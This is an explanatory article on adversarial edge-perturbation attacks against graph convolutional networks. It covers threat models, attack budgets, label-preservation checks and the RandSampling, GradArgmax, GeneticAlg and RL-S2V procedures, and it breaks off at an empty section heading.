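# Adversarial attacks on graph convolutional networks and graph augmentation as a defence

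## How a graph convolutional network classifies, and how one edge can mislead it

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network for graph data, such as papers linked by citations or people linked by friendships. It classifies each item by combining the item's own data with data from the items linked to it, so anyone who can add or remove links, called edges, can influence the result. An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to the input that makes a trained network misclassify it. Most early work on these attacks dealt with images. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) and *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) extended them to graphs. Graph augmentation, one of the defences that followed, trains the network on several altered versions of a graph, which is meant to make it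 depend less on any single edge.

### Graphs and the two tasks

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Each node usually has features, a list of numbers that describe it. For a graph with n nodes, the adjacency matrix A is an n × n table that records the edges. The entry Aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. A second table, X, holds the features, with one row per node. Most graphs in this literature are undirected, so Aᵢⱼ = Aⱼᵢ.

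In node classification, the network labels the nodes of a single graph. The usual test case is Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers with 5,429 citation links. Each paper's features record the words it contains, and its label is one of seven topics. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained their network on 140 labelled papers, 20 per topic. Training also used the words and links of the other papers, but not their labels.

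In graph classification, the network trains on many separate graphs, each with a single label, and then labels graphs outside its training set. Molecules are the standard example. The atoms are nodes, the bonds are edges, and the label might be whether the molecule works as a drug. MUTAG, a small benchmark, has 188 chemical compounds in two classes, averaging about 18 atoms and 20 bonds each.

### From neighbours to a prediction

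A GCN is a stack of layers, and each layer computes

H′ = σ(ÂHW)

Each row of the table H is one node's current vector. In the first layer, H is the feature table X. The network learns the weight matrix W in training and applies the same W to every node's vector. The activation function σ acts on each number separately. It is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. H′ is the table of new vectors, which the next layer takes as its input.

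The mixing between nodes happens in Â. To build it, first add a self-loop to every node, an edge from the node to itself, so that its own vector counts alongside those of its neighbours. Then scale each entry by the degrees of the two nodes:

Âᵢⱼ = 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) if i and j share an edge or are the same node, and 0 otherwise

where dᵢ is the degree of node i, the number of its edges including the self-loop. So the new vector of node i is a weighted combination of its own old vector and its neighbours' vectors, multiplied by W and passed through σ. A neighbour with many other connections gets a smaller weight. People call this a weighted mean, although, as *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) notes, the weights often don't add up to 1.

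One layer brings in information from direct neighbours only. A second layer mixes vectors that already contain information from their own neighbours, so K layers reach K steps. After the last layer, a softmax function turns each node's vector into a probability for each class. Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers and found that training could become difficult beyond seven. One reason deeper networks can do worse is over-smoothing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors of different nodes drift towards a common value and accuracy falls, as Bahi (2026) explains in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*. Two layers remain the most common choice, according to Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*.

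On Cora, Kipf and Welling's GCN classified 81.5% of the test papers correctly. When they removed Â, so that the network could use only each paper's own words, accuracy fell to 55.1%. The links therefore added about 26 percentage points, and an attacker exploits this reliance on them.

To classify a whole graph, the network must also combine the node vectors into a single vector, a step called pooling. The simplest methods take the sum or mean of the node vectors, neither of which depends on the order in which the nodes are listed. More elaborate methods exist, but Bahi's survey finds a plain sum or mean hard to beat.

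The GCN belongs to a wider family, the graph neural networks (GNNs), which all pass information along edges but combine it in different ways. One relative matters here because Dai and colleagues attacked it in their graph classification tests and also built their learned attacker from it. This is structure2vec, which Dai, Dai and Song (2016) introduced in *Discriminative Embeddings of Latent Variable Models for Structured Data*. In its simplest form it updates the vector μᵥ of each node v by

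μᵥ ← ReLU(W₁xᵥ + W₂ Σ μᵤ)

where xᵥ is the node's features and the sum runs over its neighbours u. Every vector starts at zero, and the update repeats for a fixed number of rounds with the same two weight matrices. (Because of the zero start, the first round uses only the node's own features, so K rounds bring in features from K − 1 steps away.) There are no degree weights: ten neighbours simply contribute ten vectors. For a graph-level prediction, structure2vec sums the node vectors and passes the result to a classifier.

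### One added edge, worked by hand

A three-node graph shows how an edge can change a prediction. The GCN in this example has one layer, a single feature per node, a weight W of 1 and no activation function, and the sign of its output determines the class. Node v has the feature −0.2, and its only neighbour, a, has the feature 1. A third node, b, has the feature −1 and no neighbours.

With self-loops, v and a both have degree 2, so v's own feature and a's feature each get a weight of 1/2. The output for v is 0.4, and v is in the positive class. An attacker then adds an edge between v and b. This raises v's degree to 3 and b's to 2, while a's stays at 2.

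| Contribution to v's output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| v's own feature (−0.2) | −0.2 × 1/2 = −0.100 | −0.2 × 1/3 = −0.067 |
| a's feature (1) | 1 × 1/2 = 0.500 | 1 × 1/√6 = 0.408 |
| b's feature (−1) | none | −1 × 1/√6 = −0.408 |
| Output | 0.400 | −0.067 |

The output is now negative and the class of v has changed, although nobody touched v's features or the network's weight.

The new edge brings in b's feature, which lowers the output by 0.408. It also raises v's degree, which changes the weights on the existing contributions: a's shrinks by 0.092 and v's own negative contribution shrinks by 0.033, for a net loss of 0.058. In this example b's feature accounts for most of the drop, and on its own would have taken the output to −0.008, just past the decision boundary. Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021), in *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, split the effect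 of edge changes in the same way for a closely related matrix, into the weights of added edges, the weights of deleted edges and the reweighting of the edges that remain. From this they derived an upper limit on how far the output can move. The limit is low when the changed edges join nodes of high degree and when the changes are not concentrated around one node. A higher degree would also reduce the effect of b's feature in this example. If v had started with 20 neighbours instead of one, the feature would have a weight of about 0.15 instead of 0.41.

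Deleting an edge can also mislead the network. Cutting the link between v and a leaves v with only its own feature and an output of −0.2, a larger change than the addition caused. But a deletion can only remove what is already there, while an added neighbour can bring in any value. With a feature of −10 at b, the output for v would be about −3.7. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) makes this argument in general form and traces the GCN's weakness to its weighted mean, which a single extreme neighbour can shift arbitrarily far. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* points out that summing or taking the maximum doesn't help. (A plain sum over v and its neighbours would go from 0.8 to −0.2 in the example.) The argument is about the worst case, though, and on a dataset like Cora, where features only record words, no existing node has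 a feature of −10. There the attacker has to look for nodes whose ordinary features shift the output in the right direction.

The edge between v and b also affects the output of node a, which it doesn't touch. The edge raises v's degree, so v's feature has a smaller weight in a's output, which rises harmlessly from 0.40 to 0.42. With a second layer of the same kind, however, a would also receive b's feature through v, and a's output would fall from 0.40 to 0.18. In general, in a GCN with K layers, changing any edge that touches a node within K steps of the target can alter the target's output.

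Pooling can hide the change in v's class. If the network sums the three outputs to classify the whole graph, the total goes from −0.20 to −0.23 and the graph keeps its class. An edge that changes one node's class may barely affect the graph's, so an attacker targeting graph classification has to look for different edges.

### Who controls the edges

Dai and colleagues give credit scoring as a plausible example, though they don't cite a recorded case. A model that rates a person's credit may take that person's connections into account, since someone with many high-credit contacts often has high credit too. A fraudster can then improve their own rating by connecting to such people on Facebook or LinkedIn, which takes almost no effort. This is the worked example with the signs reversed. It shows why edges deserve attention separately from features. A lender can check a stated income against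 documents, but it's much harder to check whether a friendship is real.

The fraudster may not need to change the account that the model is rating. Zügner and colleagues describe an attacker who hijacks a few accounts and manipulates them to change the prediction for an account the attacker does not control. This is possible because a GCN's layers mix information from neighbouring nodes. It would be impossible after training if the classifier treated each input separately.

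### Why graphs need their own attacks

To fool an image classifier, an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. The gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes with each pixel, shows which way to shift it. Zügner and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't carry over to graphs. An edge is either present or absent, so it can't be changed by a tiny amount. And although a person can see that two photographs look the same, nobody can compare two versions of a graph with thousands of nodes that way. A budget on the number of changed edges replaces the visual check, but imperfectly, since moving a single bond can turn one molecule into another.

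We can still compute a gradient by treating an edge as a number between 0 and 1. The gradient is useful, but it can be a poor estimate of the effect of adding a whole edge. In the three-node example, the gradient for the missing edge between v and b is −0.78, which predicts an output of −0.38 once the edge is fully added. The true output is −0.067. The gradient measures the effect of adding a tiny fraction of the edge, before the degrees have changed much, and here it overstates the effect of the whole edge by about two thirds.

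Trying every option is exact, but the number of options grows quickly. A graph with n nodes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the attacker can flip any of them (add the edge if it's absent, delete it if it's present). Cora has about 3.7 million possible single flips, of which only 5,429 are deletions. Testing each one is slow but feasible, whereas there are nearly 7 trillion ways to choose two.

The attacker also can't rank the single flips and take the best few, because the combined effect of several flips isn't the sum of their separate effects. In *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculated the combined effect exactly for a network layer that only sums over neighbours. The expected squared change in the output has one term for each flipped edge and another for each pair of flipped edges that share a node. When a node gains two neighbours,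 their effects reinforce each other if their features tend to be similar and partly cancel if their features tend to be opposed. In a GCN, as Dai and colleagues mention, changing one edge also means recomputing several entries of Â; the edge between v and b, for example, changed four weights.

So an attack on a graph is a search problem, and its success depends heavily on which edges the search finds. Zhang and colleagues trained ten GCNs on MUTAG and then changed 5% of the edges in the test molecules, or about one bond in an average compound. Changing edges at random did not reduce accuracy, which was 70% before and 73% after. When they chose the edges to shift the network's output vectors as far as possible, accuracy fell to 43%.

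The same method had much less effect on Cora. With 1,000 changed edges, accuracy dropped from 80.1% to 77.9%, only slightly below the 78.3% that random changes produced. The method doesn't use the labels, so it can shift the vectors a lot without causing wrong answers. Its weak result is therefore poor evidence that a GCN on Cora is safe. Zhang and colleagues also tested a simplified graph isomorphism network, a GNN that sums over neighbours without degree weights. Its accuracy fell 18 points on Cora, far more than the GCN's, but only 6 on MUTAG, where the GCN's fell 27. In these results, neither way of combining neighbours was consistently safer.

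## Setting the attacker's knowledge, budget and permitted changes

The accuracies that Zhang and colleagues measured depend on rules they fixed in advance. These rules let the attacker change a much larger share of edges on Cora (nearly a fifth) than on MUTAG. The same networks might have looked much safer or much weaker under other rules. The first decision in any robustness test is therefore what the attacker knows and which changes they may make. Security researchers call this the threat model, and a result can't be interpreted without it.

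### The attack as a maximisation

Dai and colleagues write the attack as a constrained maximisation:

maximise 𝟙[f(G̃, c) ≠ y] over G̃, subject to Eq(G, G̃, c) = 1

Here f is the trained classifier, G the original graph, c the node under attack and y its true label. (Graph classification has no c.) The term 𝟙[…] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, so the attacker scores 1 for any changed graph G̃ on which f is wrong. Eq is the equivalence indicator, which equals 1 if G and G̃ should have the same label. Without this condition, an attacker could turn a graph of one class into a genuine member of another, and a classifier that correctly changed its prediction would count as fooled.

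Dai and colleagues define the indicator in two ways. One uses a gold-standard classifier f*, which is always right, and sets Eq to 1 when f* gives G and G̃ the same label. This requires a rule that determines the label. They built such a task from random graphs, where the label is the number of separate pieces (one, two or three), which can be counted in a single pass through the graph. The attacker can add an edge inside a piece, but can't simply join two pieces, because that changes the correct label.

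No such rule exists for the topic of a paper or the honesty of an account, so the other definition applies. It permits only small modifications: at most a set number of edge flips, and no new edge between nodes that were more than a set distance apart in the original graph. Dai and colleagues justify this with friendship networks, where adding or dropping many friends at once looks suspicious, as does befriending someone with no friends in common. If the limit is two steps, a new edge can only join nodes that already share a neighbour. This would have ruled out the edge between v and b in the three-node example, since b had no neighbours.

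Their node classification tests were stricter: the attacker could delete one edge within two steps of the target and add nothing. Distance here is measured from the target to the edge, rather than between the edge's two ends as before. Anyone repeating the test has to say which measure they used.

### What the attacker knows

Dai and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to the model, from most to least informative. The examples apply them to credit scoring.

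| Level | What the attacker can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White box | Everything, including weights and gradients | An employee copies the lender's model |
| Black box with confidence scores | The predicted class and its probability | The lender shows applicants their estimated risk |
| Black box with labels only | The predicted class | Applicants learn only whether they passed |
| Restricted black box | Queries on other samples, but none on those under attack | A fraudster practises on spare accounts, then has one attempt with the real one |

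The level of knowledge determines which algorithms the attacker can run. A gradient method, for example, needs white-box access. All four levels describe what the attacker knows about the model. In the formula, the attacker also has the whole graph and the true label, which is more information than a fraudster would have if they could see little beyond their own contacts.

Other papers define the attacker's knowledge differently. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) uses a grey-box attacker, who has the training data and labels but not the model, and so trains a substitute and attacks that. It defines a black-box attacker as having no access to the labels, so readers can't tell from the term "black box" alone what an attacker had.

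How much the attacker should know depends on the purpose of the test. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, point out that an attack can only give an upper bound on robustness, since a better attack might do more damage. They therefore give their attacker full knowledge of the model and its defences to make the bound as tight as possible, though they accept that a real attacker is unlikely to know that much. A test that gives the attacker less access is a fair estimate of the risk from a particular outsider, but poor evidence that a defence works.

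### Before or after training, one node or many

An evasion attack changes the graph after the model has trained, while a poisoning attack changes it before training. Let θ(A) be the weights produced by training on graph A. The evasion attacker looks for a changed graph Ã on which the network with weights θ(A) performs badly. In a poisoning attack, the network has weights θ(Ã) instead, so the search is harder because each candidate change to the graph also changes the trained weights.

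Poisoning can do more harm than evasion for the same budget. Ngo and colleagues ran Nettack, the attack that Zügner and colleagues introduced, with one changed edge per target. It caused errors on 27.8% of targets as an evasion attack and 32.5% as a poisoning attack, averaged over three citation networks and four undefended GNNs.

Evasion tests on Cora usually use a transductive set-up, in which the training graph already contains the test papers and their links. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) proved in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that a model can then achieve perfect robustness by memorising the clean graph and using it in place of whatever the attacker supplies. Such a model loses no accuracy, but it has learned nothing that would help it classify a new paper. An inductive test prevents this by keeping the test nodes out of the graph until training is over.

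A local attack targets the prediction for one node, while a global attack targets the predictions for all test nodes together. The local attacker can alter the original graph separately for each target and use the whole budget each time, whereas the global attacker has to find one altered graph that causes as many errors as possible. An error rate averaged over local attacks therefore isn't comparable with accuracy under a global attack, even if the two budgets are numerically equal.

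### What "5%" allows

Testers set an attacker's budget as a number of edges, a share of all edges, or a percentage of the target node's degree. Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed their global attacks to change up to 15% of all edges and gave their local attacks a budget of up to 200% of the target's degree. At 70%, for instance, an attacker can make seven edge changes when the target has 10 neighbours. Scaling the budget by degree is meant to treat nodes with few neighbours and nodes with many neighbours alike.

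Two variants base the budget on the attacked nodes. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) allows a share of the edges that touch those nodes, while *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* allows a share of half the sum of their degrees. The table below shows what 5% allows on Cora under each rule, assuming 5,278 edges and, in the middle two rows, an attack on a random tenth of the nodes.

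| 5% of what | Changes allowed |
|---|---|
| All edges in the graph | 263 |
| Edges that touch the attacked nodes | about 50 |
| Half the summed degrees of the attacked nodes | about 26 |
| Edges of a single target with four neighbours | 0 |

A paper in Cora has about four neighbours on average. Replacing all four takes eight changes, so a global attacker with 263 changes could give about 30 papers an entirely new neighbourhood. A local attacker limited to 5% of the target's edges can't make any changes unless the target has at least 20 neighbours, so local tests use budgets such as 100%. The reported number of edges in Cora also varies between studies, from 5,069 to 5,278 or 5,429. It's safer to report the absolute number of changes than a percentage.

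A global budget can be combined with a cap on the changes at each node. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* mostly sets this cap at half the node's degree, rounded down, so the attacker can't add or remove any edge at a node with only one neighbour. On Cora-ML, a related citation network, an undefended GCN classified 82.5% of the test nodes correctly before any attack. With a 10% budget, accuracy fell to 57.4% without the cap and 59.2% with it. With a 25% budget, it fell to 38.0% without the cap and 48.5% with it. The cap made more difference at the larger budget, which is enough to rewire whole neighbourhoods.

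### Whether the changed graph keeps its label

A budget is only a proxy for the equivalence indicator. The classifier f* is not available for real data, so nobody knows whether the changed graph should keep its old label. Dai and colleagues worried that deleting two or more edges might change a node's true label, because most nodes have so few edges.

Extra constraints haven't solved the problem. Zügner and colleagues also required the changed graph to have a similar distribution of degrees. But *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) points out that repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two random edges can rewire a graph completely without altering that distribution. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that existing measures of how noticeable an attack is stay close to zero until the attacker has changed the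 graph severely. *AHSG* (2024) instead limits how far the attack can move a network's internal vectors, on the theory that these hold the graph's meaning. That assumes the network represents the graph correctly, which is partly what a robustness test is meant to check.

Gosch and colleagues addressed the missing f* by generating graphs themselves. Each graph had 1,000 training nodes in two classes. Two nodes had a 0.63% chance of sharing an edge if they were in the same class and a 0.15% chance if they were not, which gives a node about as many edges of each kind as a paper in Cora has. The features came from two overlapping bell curves, one per class. Because they knew how the graphs were generated, they could calculate the most probable class of any node before and after an attack. They used this calculation as the reference because no classifier can do better on average.

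They then linked each test node to nodes of the other class and counted how often its most probable class changed. The columns show results for weak features, which alone allow at most 68% accuracy, and strong features, which alone allow at most 93%.

| Edges added to the target | Class changed, weak features | Class changed, strong features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% |
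| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% |
| As many as its degree | 55.4% | 21.9% |
| Its degree plus two | 99.4% | 51.7% |

The last budget is similar to one Zügner and colleagues had used, and with weak features it changes the right answer for nearly every node. Cora has seven classes and messier data, so the percentages don't apply to it directly. But a GCN on Cora also relies heavily on the links, so the weak-feature column is the closer comparison.

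This leads to a stricter definition, under which an attack succeeds only if the classifier's prediction matches the reference's on the clean graph and the attack changes the classifier's prediction but not the reference's. Gosch and colleagues also define the opposite mistake, over-robustness, in which the reference's prediction changes but the classifier's does not. A conventional test would give a perfect score to a classifier that withstood every three-edge attack, but with weak features that classifier would be over-robust on at least 46.8% of the nodes it initially classified correctly, if those nodes are typical.

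All the GNNs tested were over-robust to some extent. For a GCN with even weaker features and an attack budget equal to the target's degree, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the measured robustness under a deliberately weak attack. This attack links the target to the other-class nodes whose features are most similar to its own. Under Nettack, the share was 11.4%. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, lowered the 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing accuracy.

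Gosch and colleagues ranked models by robustness with and without correcting for changed labels. The rankings were consistent under strong attacks, but the correction could reorder the models substantially under weak ones. A strong conventional attack can therefore still show which of two models is more robust, though the absolute figures are harder to interpret.

The evidence of over-robustness on real data is indirect. On Cora-ML, the median GCN prediction for a paper with one neighbour stayed the same after more than 10 changes under a weak attack. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most resistant predictions are over-robust, but they can't confirm it without a reference classifier.

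These experiments define the true label as the class that the evidence best supports. But a forged citation doesn't change what a paper is about, and a fake friendship doesn't make a fraudster creditworthy. If such a forgery causes even the best possible classifier to make a mistake, the attacker has won, although any model that weights edges as heavily as clean data justify would make the same mistake, not just a GCN. With molecules, however, changing a bond can change the label itself.

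### Budgets for real attackers

Several recent papers start from what an attacker in a given field could do. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) has the tester list the "fragile" pairs of nodes, between which an attacker could add or delete an edge, and then sets a budget for changes within that list. If the list holds only existing edges, the attacker can delete edges but not add them. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) argues that in bank fraud, making fake transactions is feasible but changing a customer's recorded age is less so, which favours attacks on edges.

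Some attackers cannot alter the target directly. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) lets the attacker alter only the readings of neighbouring sensors. This reduced the detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false alarms, by 36% to 50% on average. In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026), one kind of attack hurt the detector only after the attacker had injected more than 100 nodes. How serious that threat is depends on how easily the attacker can add nodes.

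For node classification, Ngo and colleagues regard a single changed edge as a realistic budget. In their benchmark of more than 453,000 experiments, evasion attacks that changed one edge misled an undefended GCN on 13% to 32% of the targets in Cora, depending on the attack. The choice of targets also affected the results. Most earlier work attacked the 10 nodes the model classified most confidently, the 10 it classified least confidently and 20 chosen at random, which can leave out well-connected nodes. When Ngo and colleagues included well-connected nodes, the attacks misled undefended models on only 5% to 28% of them. A tester can therefore make a model look fragile by picking nodes with few neighbours.

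### What a test must state

- The dataset, its edge count, and whether the training graph contained the test nodes.
- Whether the attacker changes the graph before or after training.
- Whether the attack is local or global, and how the tester chose the targets.
- What the attacker can see of the model, its defences, the graph and the labels.
- Which edges or features the attacker can change, and whether the target's own are among them.
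- The budget as an absolute number of changes, with any cap per node.
- Why the changed graph should keep its label, or an admission that nobody checked.

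## The four attack procedures of Dai and colleagues

Dai and colleagues published four procedures for finding a harmful change that obeys the rules a tester has set: RandSampling, GradArgmax, GeneticAlg and RL-S2V. All four are evasion attacks that change only edges. The equivalence indicator filters out any proposed change that breaks the rules. Which procedure an attacker can use depends mostly on what information the attacker can get from the target model.

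### RandSampling

RandSampling makes m permitted changes to a graph's edges, chosen at random. For each change, the attacker picks a pair of nodes at random and adds an edge between them, or removes the edge if there already is one. If the rules forbid the change, the attacker undoes it and draws another pair. The attack needs no information about the model. Drawing a pair takes the same time on a graph of any size, but checking the rules can take longer, for example when it means counting the graph's connected components.

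The method is mainly useful as a baseline, because a more elaborate attack that does no better has gained nothing from its search. The comparison is fair only if both attacks get a similar number of attempts, since an attacker who can query the target could keep trying random changes until one works. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021), for instance, allowed its random baseline up to 400 queries.

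### GradArgmax

GradArgmax treats each edge as a number between 0 and 1, as in the gradient calculation for the three-node graph. Every pair of nodes u and v gets a coefficient αᵤᵥ, which is 1 if they share an edge and 0 if they don't. Each node then receives the vectors of all other nodes, multiplied by these coefficients. For structure2vec, the update becomes

μᵥ ← ReLU(W₁xᵥ + W₂ Σ αᵤᵥμᵤ)

where the sum now runs over every node u instead of v's neighbours only. Absent edges contribute zero, so the network's output stays the same. But the attacker can now calculate how the loss, the network's error on the true label, would respond if a missing edge began to appear.

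The attack has four steps:

1. Run the network on the graph and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every αᵤᵥ.
3. Read the sign. A positive gradient means that a larger coefficient would raise the loss, so the attacker wants to add the edge. A negative gradient means that the attacker wants to delete it.
4. Make the permitted change with the largest gradient, ignoring the sign, and continue until the budget runs out.

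Some pairs have no useful move. The gradients below are invented, for a graph with four nodes.

| Pair | Edge present? | Gradient of the loss | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| p–q | yes | +0.9 | none, as the edge is already there |
| p–r | no | −0.8 | none, as there is nothing to delete |
| q–s | yes | −0.7 | delete |
| r–s | no | +0.5 | add |
| q–r | yes | −0.2 | delete |
| p–s | no | +0.1 | add |

With a budget of two, the attacker deletes q–s and adds r–s. The pairs with the two largest gradients, p–q and p–r, can't be used. Raising the coefficient of p–q would increase the loss, but that coefficient is already 1, and the coefficient of p–r can't fall below 0. The published formula ranks pairs by the absolute value of the gradient, so a program that follows it literally picks these two pairs and leaves the graph unchanged. The program should discard such pairs before ranking the rest.

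The published equations also don't specify whether the attacker recalculates the gradients after each flip. Recalculating requires another pass through the network, but it's safer because a flip in a GCN also changes the weights of other edges.

GradArgmax can make the wrong choice even when it changes only one edge. In the three-node graph, the gradient of v's output is −0.78 for the missing edge to b and +0.30 for the existing edge to a. The attacker wants to lower the output, and the gradients suggest that either adding the edge to b or deleting the edge to a would do so. GradArgmax adds the edge to b because its gradient is larger in magnitude, but deleting the edge to a lowers the output further. Either change flips the class here, so the mistake doesn't affect the result, but it could for a node further from the decision boundary.

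GradArgmax needs white-box access because the attacker uses the network's weights to compute gradients. The computation required is at least proportional to |V|², where |V| is the number of nodes, because every pair of nodes has a coefficient. Cora's 3.7 million pairs are manageable. Dai and colleagues also used Finance, a network of one day's transactions at an e-commerce company, which has 2,382,980 nodes and about 2.8 trillion pairs. At four bytes each, the gradients alone would fill about 11 terabytes. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't handle large graphs without some approximation. The attacker needs gradients for only a few existing edges if the rules permit only deletions near the target, as in their node classification tests.

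### GeneticAlg

GeneticAlg needs no gradients. It keeps a population of candidate graphs, each a permitted modification of the original, and improves them over several rounds by imitating natural selection. Dai and colleagues used a population of 100 graphs and ran 10 rounds.

The attacker begins each round by measuring the fitness of every candidate. It submits each one to the target model and computes the loss from the probability that the model assigns to the true class. A higher loss means a fitter candidate. The attacker then selects the candidates that will breed, either by taking the fittest or by drawing at random with better odds for fitter ones.

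Crossover combines two selected graphs. The child keeps every edge that both parents have, plus a random subset of the edges that only one parent has. Suppose one parent was made by adding edge e₁ and deleting e₂, and the other by adding e₃ and deleting e₄. The parents differ only in these four edges, so the child may have any combination of the four changes. If the budget is two changes, a program has to repair or reject any child with three or four.

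Mutation makes smaller adjustments. For each flipped pair (u, v) in a candidate, it replaces one end with some probability, moving the flip to (u, v′) or (u′, v). This introduces pairs that neither parent contained. Dai and colleagues tuned the crossover and mutation rates between 0.1 and 0.5.

The method needs confidence scores to compare failed attempts. Suppose one candidate lowers the probability of the true class from 0.95 to 0.60 and another leaves it at 0.95. The loss is 0.51 for the first and 0.05 for the second, so the first is the better parent. If the model returned only labels, both would count as failures, and selection would be no better than chance until a candidate succeeded.

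The time needed to propose an attack grows in proportion to |V| + |E|, where |E| is the number of edges, because most of it is spent running the target model. The constant factor is large, though, since scoring 100 candidates in each of 10 rounds takes 1,000 queries for every graph or node under attack. The operator of a real service might notice that many queries or charge for them.

The settings may also make evolutionary search look weaker than it is. Akhondzadeh and colleagues, who developed a later evolutionary attack, consider GeneticAlg's components poorly designed. If GeneticAlg fails against a model, that is weak evidence that a better evolutionary search would also fail.

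### RL-S2V

The three methods above start afresh on each new graph. RL-S2V instead trains on many graphs to learn a general strategy for choosing edges. Its name combines reinforcement learning with structure2vec. In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its choices to increase those rewards.

Dai and colleagues define the attack as a game of fixed length:

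- The state is the graph as modified so far, together with the target node if the task is node classification.
- An action is the flip of one pair of nodes.
- The reward is +1 if the final graph makes the target model give a wrong label and −1 if it doesn't. Every earlier step earns 0.
- The game lasts exactly m steps. If fewer flips are enough, the attacker can spend the others on dummy edges.

The ±1 reward requires only the predicted label. If the attacker can also see the model's confidence, it can use the final loss as the reward. *Reinforcement learning on graphs* (Nie, Chen and Wang, 2022) lists only the loss-based reward, so anyone comparing results should check which reward the attacker used.

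### How the attacker values a flip

Because the reward comes only at the end, the attacker has to work out which earlier flips deserve credit for it. RL-S2V does this with Q-learning. Let Q(s, a) be the final reward that follows if the attacker takes action a in state s and then plays as well as possible. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the graph after the flip and the maximum is over all next actions a′. (The general formula multiplies the second term by a discount factor, which Dai and colleagues set to 1.)

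Suppose the budget is two, and flips A and B fool the model together but not separately. Choosing B after A earns a reward of +1. The value of choosing A first is the best value available afterwards, so it is also +1, even though A alone doesn't fool the model. A first flip that can't lead to success has a value of −1. Q-learning can therefore find a pair of flips that an attacker would miss by judging each one on its own.

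At the beginning of training the values are unknown, and the attacker estimates them from experience. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), a survey, gives the standard update, which without discounting is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where η is a small step size. If the current estimate is 0.2, the best next estimate is 0.8, the immediate reward is 0 and η is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.26. To discover good flips in the first place, a Q-learning program usually makes the highest-scoring choice but sometimes picks one at random, as Nie and colleagues explain.

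The simplest form of Q-learning stores its estimates in a table with an entry for each state and action. This is impractical for graphs because two flips can turn a single 50-node graph into about 750,000 different graphs, and a table built for one graph would be useless on the next. RL-S2V therefore uses a neural network to estimate Q.

### Choosing one edge as two nodes

A graph with |V| nodes has |V|² ordered pairs, and scoring all of them at every step is slow. RL-S2V chooses the two ends of the edge one after the other, with a separate function for each choice:

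Q₁(s, u) = max over v of Q₂(s, u, v)

Q₂(s, u, v) = r + max over u′ of Q₁(s′, u′)

Q₁ estimates the best result the attacker can get from a flip that involves u, whatever the other end turns out to be. The attacker takes the node with the highest score and then uses Q₂ to score every possible partner v. The flip happens only after both choices. (In the paper's general formula, the last term contains the old state s, but the step-by-step version correctly has the new one.)

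With 50 nodes, the attacker computes 50 scores for the first end of the edge and 50 for the second, or 100 in total, instead of 2,500 for all ordered pairs. In an undirected graph, scoring each distinct pair once would take only 1,225 scores. But the gap grows quickly with the number of nodes, and on Cora the attacker computes 5,416 node scores instead of about 3.7 million pair scores.

This saving requires Q₁ to score a node before the attacker has examined its partners. If Q₁ scores u too low, the attacker never considers the pairs that start from u, although it may still consider the same edge starting from the other node.

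### Scoring nodes with structure2vec

To compute the scores, the attacker runs its own structure2vec network on the current graph. This gives a vector μᵤ for each node, which reflects the node's features and surroundings. The attacker also needs a summary μ(s) of the whole state. For graph classification, this is the sum of all node vectors. For node classification, it is the sum of the vectors near the target, joined to the target's own vector. Then

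Q₁(s, u) = w · σ(W[μᵤ, μ(s)])

where the square brackets join the two vectors end to end, and w and W are learned weights. Q₂ has the same form, with the partner's vector μᵥ as a third input and its own set of weights.

Dai and colleagues found that one Q₁ and one Q₂ were usually enough for all m steps, without training separate functions for each step. They tuned the number of structure2vec rounds between one and five. They also tried Advantage Actor-Critic, which learns the probabilities of actions directly, but Q-learning trained more stably.

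A full game on one graph goes as follows:

1. Compute the node vectors of the current graph.
2. Score every node with Q₁ and pick the first end.
3. Score every partner with Q₂ and pick the second end.
4. Add the edge if it's absent, or delete it if it's present.
5. Repeat until m flips are complete, then query the target model and record +1 or −1.
6. During training, use the recorded moves and rewards to improve both functions.

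When the budget is a single deletion, as in Dai and colleagues' node classification tests, step 5 comes after one flip. With no later flips to plan for, Q-learning reduces to predicting which deletion will work. An attacker who can query the target could instead try each permitted deletion, which is exact and needs no training.

### Attacking graphs without queries

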